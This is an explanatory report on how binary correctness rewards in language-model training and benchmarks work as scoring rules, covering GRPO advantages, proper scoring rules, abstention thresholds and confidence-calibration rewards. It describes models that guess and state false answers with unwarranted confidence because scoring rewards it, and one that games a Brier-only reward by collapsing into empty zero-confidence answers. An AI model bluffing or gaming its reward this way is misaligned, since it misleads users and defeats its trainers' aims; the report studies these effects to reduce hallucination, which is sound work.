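# Binary correctness rewards as scoring rules: why guessing pays, and how far this explains hallucination

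## Background: how answers are scored and what a scoring rule is

Developers train and compare language models, which are programs that produce text, largely by scoring their answers to questions. The usual score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In training, this score is called a binary correctness reward, and its average over a test is the model's accuracy. Several groups of researchers argue that this scoring helps explain why language models hallucinate, meaning that they present plausible false statements as fact.

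Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model that has no usable record of someone's birthday can guess a day or abstain, which means declining to answer, usually with some form of "I don't know". Most people who ask for a birthday would rather the model abstain than make up a date, but guessing has a slightly higher expected score. The expected score of a response is the average it would earn over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the products. For a blind guess among 365 days, that is (1/365 × 1) + (364/365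 × 0), or about 0.0027. For abstaining, it is exactly 0.

### Training and testing a language model

Developers build a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Spelling and grammar patterns recur constantly in the text, so a pretrained model rarely gets them wrong, but a private person's birthday may occur once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same argument, point out that such a model may still complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date, because a date normally follows such words.

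Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it useful. It includes training on example instructions with good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. In the older form of reinforcement learning for language models, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and assigns the rewards.

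Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the second model with a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for post-training a family of open models. The program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer or, if the response is computer code, runs the code against a set of tests (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that RLVR works only where a program can verify the output, as in mathematics and coding, so developers still need human preferences for other tasks.

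Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the standard RLVR reward as a formula. If y is the model's answer and y* the reference answer, then

R(y, y*) = 1 if y is equivalent to y*, and 0 otherwise.

This reward gives "I don't know" a 0, like any other answer that does not match the reference, even if nobody meant to punish abstention. Real checkers also make mistakes (one that compares text literally may reject "0.5" where the reference has "1/2"), but the argument about guessing would hold even for a perfect checker.

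Testing works similarly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed grading method, and its main score is usually the share that a model gets right.

### How a score becomes behaviour

A score can shape a model through its training updates. In RLVR, the most common method of turning rewards into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

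An easier version of the birthday question asks only for the month, which in this example is October. The trainer samples a group of four answers from the model, and the checker gives each one a reward. The group mean is the sum of the rewards divided by four, here 1/4 = 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
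|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| October | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| July | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update then makes the answer with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so in a long response the reasoning that led to "October" becomes more likely along with the word itself.

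The last column divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they differ from one another. Some versions of the method leave out this step. For k correct answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*), which here is √3/4, or about 0.43. Dividing by it makes every advantage in this group about 2.3 times as large without changing their signs or order. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO, because they argue that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

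In the table, "I don't know" does exactly as badly as the two wrong months. Its advantage can never be positive in any group, because its reward is always 0 and the group mean is never below 0. But if all four answers fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the question doesn't push the model in any direction. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If the question asks for the full birthday and the model always guesses blindly, about 98.9% of groups of four would be silent. With groups of 64, the size in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, about 84% still would be. On questions this hopeless, the binary reward seldom teaches the model to guess. It mostly leaves the model's habit from earlier training unchanged, whether that habit is guessing or abstaining. The push against abstention comes from questions on which guesses succeed reasonably often.

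Scores also affect models through developers' choices. Developers train many versions of a model, trying different data and methods, and keep what does well on the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar, except that it guesses where A would say it was unsure. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B gets the higher accuracy, and a developer who chooses by accuracy releases B. This can happen even if no training update ever used the benchmark's score. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues mostly emphasize this second route and argue that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. This route is also harder to study, since an outside researcher can rerun a training method but not a company's decision about what to release.

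### Stated confidence and calibration

Besides guessing or abstaining, a model can give an answer and attach a probability to it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who reads a case report written by a model. A confident wrong diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment, and an abstention leaves the doctor without guidance. "Condition A, with 60% confidence" gives the doctor a possible diagnosis and an idea of how far to trust it, provided that about 60% of the answers the model gives with that confidence are correct.

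Stated confidence is meaningful when it is calibrated, which means that it matches the frequency of being right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, it rains on about 40% of those days, and the same holds for forecasts of 10% or 90%. Likewise, when a calibrated language model gives answers with 40% confidence, about 40% of them are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Damani and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence. They take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, or 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It states 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 right, so the gap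 is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Forecasts can have a low ECE without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning forecasts that concentrate their probability on few outcomes. A measure that accounts for both calibration and sharpness has to score each forecast against what happened.

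### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and the eventual outcome and returns a number. The subject began with Brier's (1950) complaint about incentives in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for the United States Weather Bureau. Forecasters there could improve their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a system of marks that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

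The solution now bears Brier's name. For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. (Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which gives exactly twice the modern figure.)

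Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and the forecaster knows it. A report of 0.7 costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 1.0 costs nothing if it rains and a full point if it stays dry, so its expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. False certainty therefore costs the forecaster 0.09 on average. Nor is there some cleverer report in between, because for any report q the expected penalty works out as

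0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The second term is zero when q = 0.7 and positive otherwise. The remaining 0.21 comes from the unpredictability of the weather, and no choice of q can lower it.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true probability is always among the best reports, and strictly proper if it is always the only best report. The Brier score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define both terms using the expected penalty, as this report does. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximize, which only reverses the signs.

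Some reasonable-looking rules are improper. One example is a rule whose penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance. With a 0.7 chance of rain, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1.0 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. One of them gives a penalty of 1 when the report lies on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.3 whether the report is 0.7, 0.51 or 1.0. The honest report minimizes the expected penalty, but so does every other report above 50%.

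A score can discourage guessing without requiring a stated probability. A three-way reward gives separate values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Here, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds the answering threshold, t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With L = 0, the threshold is 0 and the reward is binary again. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests print these scoring terms in the question itself, and call a question that does so an open rubric.

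### The claim in two parts

The case against binary scoring combines a mathematical claim with an explanation of hallucination. The mathematical claim is that binary scoring rewards guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. This follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

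The explanatory claim is that models hallucinate because binary scoring rewards guessing. In Kalai and colleagues' version, pretraining produces the first false statements, and accuracy-based scoring is why they persist through post-training despite the many methods developers have for reducing them. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false even though the arithmetic is right. It requires that the scores in actual use are binary, and that training and selection follow those scores closely enough for a small advantage from guessing to affect what models do.

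An explanation of hallucination also has to cover the tone of the answers. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same mark to "15 June" and to "15 June, but I am guessing". The scoring can explain why a model names a date, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model leaves out the warning.

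## What a binary reward pays for

Guessing helps on any question for the same reason it does in the birthday example. If a model's best answer has probability p of matching the reference answer, a binary correctness reward gives that answer p on average and gives an abstention 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

Under binary scoring, test-takers have the same reason to guess whatever their attitude to risk, because a wrong answer scores 0, the same as abstaining. This differs from a bet that is favourable on average, which people often turn down because they might lose money. Kalai and colleagues therefore call guessing a dominant strategy.

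### Observation 1 and its proof

Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1, which covers a test-taker who is unsure which answers the grader will accept. For a given question, let R be the set of plausible responses, assumed finite, and let A be the abstentions in R. A grader g scores every response in R. It is binary if every score is 0 or 1, at least one response scores 1, and every abstention scores 0.

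The test-taker knows the question and which responses are abstentions, but it doesn't know which binary grader it faces. Its beliefs are therefore a probability distribution over binary graders. For the birthday question there are 365 possible graders (leaving out leap years), one for each date that might be correct. By Observation 1, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever these beliefs are.

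The proof takes a few lines. Because scores are 0 or 1, a response's expected score is simply the probability that the grader gives it a 1. For an abstention that probability is 0. But every binary grader gives a 1 to some response, so the probabilities over all responses must add up to at least 1:

Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ Pr[g(r) = 1 for some r in R] = 1.

At least one response must have a positive probability of scoring, because the probabilities couldn't add up to 1 if they were all zero. Abstentions always score zero, so that response is not an abstention and has a higher expected score than any abstention.

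The same inequality gives a minimum value for guessing. If R contains n responses that are not abstentions, the best of them has an expected score of at least 1/n. With 365 dates, this minimum is about 0.0027, the expected score of a blind guess. Any information about the person can only raise the best response's expected score.

The most obvious assumption behind this result is that some answer would score. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of a minor character in a novel that never mentions one. If the checker marks every date wrong and also marks "I don't know" wrong, all responses earn 0 and guessing ties with abstaining. Observation 1 doesn't cover this case, since a grader that gives only zeros is not binary in the required sense. But a tie is still no reason to abstain, and a test-taker who is only 99% sure that the question has no answer does better by guessing, because a guess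 might score.

Abstentions must also earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues mention an exception, the Bias Benchmark for QA. Many of its questions describe a scene without establishing who did what, then ask who was to blame. The reference answer to those questions is that you can't tell, so "I don't know" earns the full point.

Finally, the test-taker has to know that the grading is binary. The 2025 preprint states this assumption explicitly, while the journal version builds it into the test-taker's beliefs, which cover only binary graders. A model answering an ordinary benchmark question usually gets no description of the grading. If it assigned some probability to a grader that deducts points for errors, abstaining could be its best response. This matters for a model that reasons about how to score well, but much less in training, where updates make high-reward responses more probable whether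 or not the model has any information about how the checker works.

To maximize a binary score, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. It has to rank its candidate answers to do this, but it doesn't need to know how likely the top one is to be right. If two candidates have chances of 60% and 40%, it should give the first, and the same is true if the chances are 6% and 4%.

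### Is the reward improper?

People who work on calibration sometimes object that a binary reward is not a proper scoring rule. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Narrow Decision Models*, where they design small models that choose among fixed options, such as which office should handle a letter from a court. They write that a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise makes accuracy the objective, and they expect the resulting model to be overconfident.

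A binary reward scores an answer, whereas a scoring rule scores a probability, so whether the reward is proper depends on which probability is meant. Suppose a model has to name the month someone was born, and its knowledge of the person supports October with probability 0.6 and November with 0.4.

The report could be a number that the model states alongside its answer, as in "October, with 60% confidence". The checker grades only the month, so if October has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.60 whether the model states 60%, 5% or 100%. The reward is technically a proper scoring rule, since no report scores better than the true probability, but it is not strictly proper, since every other number scores just as well. It gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it. To break the tie, the reward has to depend on the stated number. Damani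 and colleagues do this by adding a Brier term.

Training still affects stated confidence despite this indifference. Under GRPO every token of a response gets the same advantage, so if a response happens to pair "October" with "100%" and is correct, training makes both more likely. The reward doesn't correct the confidence if it then drifts away from the truth, but it also doesn't favour drift in either direction.

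The other candidate is the probability with which the model produces each answer. A language model samples its responses, and a model that is honest in this sense would say "October" 60% of the time and "November" 40% of the time. To see what the reward does to these frequencies, imagine many people about whom the model has the same thin information, 60% of them born in October and 40% in November. The model can't tell them apart, so it uses the same sampling probabilities for all of them. If it says "October" with probability q, its expected reward is

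0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

With q = 0.6, honest sampling earns 0.52 on average, while always saying "October" earns 0.60. Honest sampling is not even a local optimum, because the expected reward rises linearly with the probability of saying "October". Each further 0.1 of probability moved to October adds 0.02, wherever the model starts. The best policy is therefore to always give the more likely answer, even if it is only slightly more likely.

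Statisticians call this the linear score, because the forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery confirm that it is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal", and note that it encourages forecasters to overpredict the outcomes they already think most likely. In their example, a forecaster believes that a continuous quantity follows the standard bell curve. Reporting that curve has an expected linear score of about 0.28. Reporting instead that the quantity surely lies within half a unit of the centre, with every value in that band equally likely, has an expected score of about 0.38, although the forecaster believes there is only a 38% chance that it lies there. For a yes/no event, the linear score is the same rule as the distance penalty from the background section.

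The zero-one score is closely related to the linear score, but it is proper. The model reports all its probabilities, and the grader picks the most likely answer and marks only that. For a yes/no event, this is the 50% rule from the background section. Gneiting and Raftery list the score as proper but not strictly proper, so exaggeration gains nothing under it. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show that the linear score becomes the zero-one score if the grader replaces each report with the one that would do best under the linear score. The forecaster has no need to round 0.6 up to 1, because the grader will do it. They also correct blog posts that call the zero-one score improper, though they agree that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance.

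The table compares these scores and the Brier score for the same beliefs. The middle three columns are expected rewards, so higher is better. The last is an expected penalty, so lower is better.

| Probability given to October | Number stated beside "October" | Grader marks the likelier month | Model samples a month | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.502 | 0.248 |
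| 0.60 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.280 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The honest report is the unique best choice only in the Brier column. In RLVR the trainer samples the answers, so the fourth column describes training. The objection is therefore right in the sense that an improper rule scores the model's own probabilities.

Pretraining instead penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, a score that Gneiting and Raftery list as strictly proper. If 60% of comparable texts continue with "October" and 40% with "November", the model minimizes its expected penalty by assigning them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Assigning "October" a probability of 1 would incur an infinite penalty the first time a text continued with "November". Moving from pretraining to binary rewards therefore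 replaces a score that is optimized by matching the frequencies with one that is optimized by always giving the most likely answer.

How much harm this does depends on who uses the probabilities. Someone who wants a single month is better off with a model that always says "October", since it is right 60% of the time rather than 52%. But the change harms anyone who treats variation in the model's answers as a sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues test a method that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers differ. If the model in this example gave each month as often as that month was likely to be correct, its two answers would differ 48% of the time. Once it has learned to always say "October", they never differ, so the check detects nothing, although the model is still wrong 40% of the time.

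### The threshold for answering

Neither of these probabilities is involved when a model chooses between answering and abstaining. That is a decision, and a score affects it by setting the chance of being right above which answering is worthwhile. Let a correct answer earn C, an abstention A and a wrong answer W. Answering has the higher expected score when

pC + (1 − p)W > A, that is, when p > (A − W)/(C − W).

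With a binary reward, A and W are both 0, so the threshold is 0. Setting C = 1, A = 0 and W = −L gives the formula from the background section, t = L/(1 + L). At the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward.

This rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked it out for pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters and can reject one they can't make out. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the analysis to a 1957 paper by Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in its modern form. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct classification and c for a rejection, the machine should reject when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c.

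A binary reward fits this scheme with c = 1, since abstaining forgoes the same point as an error, and the threshold 1 − c is then 0. Researchers who study rejection with two classes usually assume that c is below 1/2. The likelier class always has a probability of at least 1/2, so if c were higher, rejecting would never be better than answering. For a yes/no question, binary scoring therefore sets c at twice the value where abstaining stops being useful.

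The table compares different penalties for an imaginary model whose chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions of a test. Its confidence on each question equals that chance. The table shows the model's results if it answers only above the threshold, and the last column gives its average score if it answers everything.

| Error penalty L | Answering threshold t | Correct | Wrong | Average score, using the threshold | Average score, answering everything |
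|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 0.125 | −1 |
| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | −4 |

With L = 1, the model abstains on half the questions, and the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 12.5%. It also gives up some correct answers, because it skips questions that it had, for example, a 40% chance of getting right. Ranking the four policies by accuracy would therefore put the first one on top.

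A binary reward gives a model credit for finding right answers but none for recognizing when it has failed to find one. The two score columns are equal when wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), so a model that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong scores no higher than one that can't and answers everything. With a penalty, that ability raises the score, and the gain grows with the penalty.

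The model's answers are more reliable than the threshold alone might suggest. With L = 1, it answers questions on which its chance of being right is between 50% and 100%, and it gets 75% of them right. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that accuracy on the answered questions is at least t, provided that the model's probabilities are correct and it follows the rule exactly. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. A model that believes its chance is 80% when it is really 60% will answer under L = 3 and lose 0.6 points on average, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

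Someone also has to choose L. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right value depends on the situation, since inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Some researchers avoid the choice by fixing an acceptable error rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a version in which the system answers as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among its answers below a target. That target may be easier to agree on than a penalty for abstaining, which can be hard to specify.

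The 2025 preprint correctly gives the penalty for a threshold t as t/(1 − t), but then pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The penalty should be 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the 2026 version. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

### Penalties and credit for abstaining

A test can also discourage guessing without taking points away. It can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and partial credit for an abstention. If the credit is 0.75, answering is worthwhile when p is above 0.75, which is the threshold that a penalty of 3 produces. The two schemes are in fact the same scheme on different scales:

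| | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.75 from every score | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Multiply every score by 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

For any threshold t below 1, subtracting t from all three scores and then dividing them by 1 − t turns a credit of t into a penalty of t/(1 − t). More generally, adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which response is best, because the constant cancels in the subtractions in the threshold (A − W)/(C − W) and the multiplier cancels in the division.

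Kalai and colleagues give credit for abstaining in their own experiment because they find it easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75%, it makes sense to answer when one is more than 75% likely to be right. But a model that always abstains averages 75% on the credit scale and 0 on the penalty scale, so a reader who saw only the credit score might think it was a good model.

Giving errors a negative score is not enough to discourage guessing. A trainer who wants a more careful model might give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. If "everything else" includes abstentions, this is the ordinary binary reward multiplied by 2 with 1 subtracted, and the threshold is still 0. The threshold depends on the gap between the scores for an abstention and an error, as a fraction of the gap between the scores for a correct answer and an error.

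In training, the gap affects the model through the advantages. In the background section's group of one correct month, two wrong months and one "I don't know", the binary reward gave the abstention an advantage of −0.25. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1, −3, −3 and 0, and the group mean is −1.25. The abstention's advantage becomes 0 − (−1.25) = +1.25, so the update makes it more likely. The correct answer still has the largest advantage, +2.25.

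GRPO also complicates the claim that only the threshold matters. It subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any added constant or multiplier, consistent with the theory. But He and colleagues show that the division can also remove the effect of the penalty. In a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions, the rewards lie 0.5 above and below their mean when L = 0, and 5 above and below it when L = 9. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The size of the penalty affects the normalized advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes, and He and colleagues observed that such groups were rare in training. Leaving out the division preserves the effect of the penalty, but then multiplying all the rewards by 10 also makes the advantages 10 times as large, so scales that are equivalent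 in theory may train differently.

### What exactly is wrong with the binary reward

Under the threshold formula, the incentive to guess comes from giving abstentions the same score as errors, not from having only two reward values. A question can end in a correct answer, an abstention or a wrong answer, so a reward with two values has to give two of these outcomes the same score. The usual choice groups abstentions with errors, which makes A equal to W and the threshold 0. A trainer could instead give 1 to both correct answers and abstentions and 0 to errors. That reward is also binary, but its threshold is 1, so a model that maximized it would never guess and might never answer anything. This becomes a practical risk once trainers reward abstentions.

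Rewards of only 0 and 1 can even produce an intermediate threshold for answering. Suppose the trainer draws a random number for each abstention and gives it 1 point with probability 0.75 and 0 points otherwise. An abstention is then worth 0.75 points on average, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A fixed partial credit of 0.75 would set the same threshold with less noise, so there is little practical reason to use the random scheme, but it shows that the number of reward values is not the cause of the guessing.

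The fault in binary scoring is that an abstention scores no higher than an error. This violates the ranking in OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which, as Kalai and colleagues summarize them, place a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any score that follows this ranking has C above A and A above W, so its threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1. The ranking doesn't settle where in that range the threshold should lie, so people can reasonably disagree about L.

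## Rewards that make honest confidence pay

An error penalty can determine whether a model should answer. To determine how sure the model should sound when it answers, the reward must also depend on the confidence it states.

Damani and colleagues do this in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

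R = c − (q − c)².

This is the binary reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At 60% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. At 100% confidence, the rewards are 1 and −1.

### The two properties of the RLCR reward

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected reward is

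p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

For a fixed answer, p is fixed and only the last term depends on q. That term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. Overstating p lowers the reward as much as understating it by the same amount, so an error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the reward by 0.04. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that if the trainer multiplies the Brier term by a weight k, the loss becomes k(q − p)².

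With an honest report, the expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues' theorem compares only honest reports, but the formula covers dishonest ones too. If an answer has probability p of being correct, no confidence report can raise its expected reward above p², so the model can't do better by giving a less likely answer and misstating its confidence.

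For a model whose knowledge supports October with probability 0.6 and November with 0.4, the expected rewards are:

| Response | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| October, 60% confidence | 0.36 |
| October, 100% confidence | 0.20 |
| November, 40% confidence | 0.16 |
| "I don't know", 0% confidence | 0 |
| November, 100% confidence | −0.20 |

RLCR still rewards an honest guess more than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday, with an honest confidence of 1/365, has an expected reward of about 0.0000075, while "I don't know" gets 0. But RLCR penalizes bluffing, since the same guess at 100% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.99. A model that maximizes this reward would name a date and add that it is almost certainly wrong. The reader can then decide whether to use the answer, or a program can decide whether to show it.

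Like the binary reward, RLCR favours always saying "October", which earns 0.36 on average, over honest sampling, which earns 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28. The model's doubt then appears only in its stated confidence, and it never answers "November".

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by having the model list K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer minus the average of the K Brier scores. If the confidences are honest, an answer with probability p of being correct adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This increases with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. In one of the paper's medical examples, the model lists tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

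### How much a correct answer must be worth

The second property is less certain to hold than the first. A reward that penalizes misjudged confidence might lead the model to give an answer that is certainly wrong, because its confidence in such an answer is easy to judge. An empty answer or an invented thirteenth month, given with 0% confidence, gets a perfect Brier score.

If the trainer used only the Brier penalty, an honest confidence report would have an expected reward of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This reward is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model can always maximize it by giving an answer that is surely wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it collapsed into empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

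The bonus for correctness has to outweigh this temptation. Let a correct answer earn a bonus of λ, and let S(q, c) be the penalty from any proper scoring rule. With an honest report, the expected reward is

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

The model prefers likelier answers if W never falls as p rises. When p changes slightly, the best q changes too, but near its best value a small change in q has almost no effect on the expected reward. The slope of W is therefore just the difference between what a right answer and a wrong answer earn at that confidence, λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). (The published proof drops λ and reverses the other two signs in its last line, but states the resulting condition correctly.) The condition is

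S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

In other words, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same honest confidence. For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so the equal weighting in RLCR only just satisfies the condition. If λ were 0.5, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.04, which is lower than the reward for the invented month.

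The logarithmic score, or log loss, gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is strictly proper, so reporting honest confidence in a given answer still gives the best expected score. But it fails the condition for every λ, because the left side becomes ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

With λ = 1, an answer with p = 0.5 earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses ln 2, or 0.693, for its uncertainty, so its expected reward is −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with q = 0, earns exactly 0. The invented month therefore has a higher expected reward than October at 60%, or any other real answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers this cutoff but doesn't remove it. Damani and colleagues saw a model trained with the log version stop giving real answers in a toy prediction task,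 though not on ordinary questions.

Even the Brier version offers little incentive to improve an answer that is probably wrong. The expected reward is p² when a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, so raising that probability from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003, compared with 0.01 under a binary reward. Above 50%, the Brier version gives the larger gain, and going from 90% to 91% adds 0.018. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that when correctness and the Brier term have equal weight, the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one (0, at zero confidence). One remedy it tries is to give the Brier term a weight of 1/3. A correct answer then always earns at least 2/3, and the step from 1% to 2% adds about 0.0068. However, the lower weight also cuts the penalty for misreporting confidence to a third.

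### The same reward from error penalties

RLCR's reward is an average of error penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reward for an answering threshold t: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. It then averages this reward over all thresholds.

The penalty becomes enormous as t approaches 1, so the reward needs rescaling first. Multiplying all three values by 1 − t leaves the best response unchanged and gives

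- 1 − t for a correct answer,
- 0 for an abstention,
- −t for a wrong answer.

The model now states its confidence q once, and a simple rule acts on it by showing the answer if q exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. At thresholds above q the reward is 0. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 therefore involves only the thresholds below q:

- for a correct answer, ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
- for a wrong answer, ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −q²/2

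Doubling these gives 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², the two values of the RLCR reward. He et al. present the derivation in this form. Wu et al. score the three outcomes 1, 2t − 1 and −1, which is twice the scale above plus 2t − 1. The added term averages to zero over t, so the result is the same.

The derivation also shows why a correct answer at zero confidence earns nothing. When q = 0, the rule abstains at every threshold, so whether the answer was right can't affect the reward. The derivation also shows why the bonus for correctness is large enough that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. This holds at each threshold, and averaging over thresholds preserves it.

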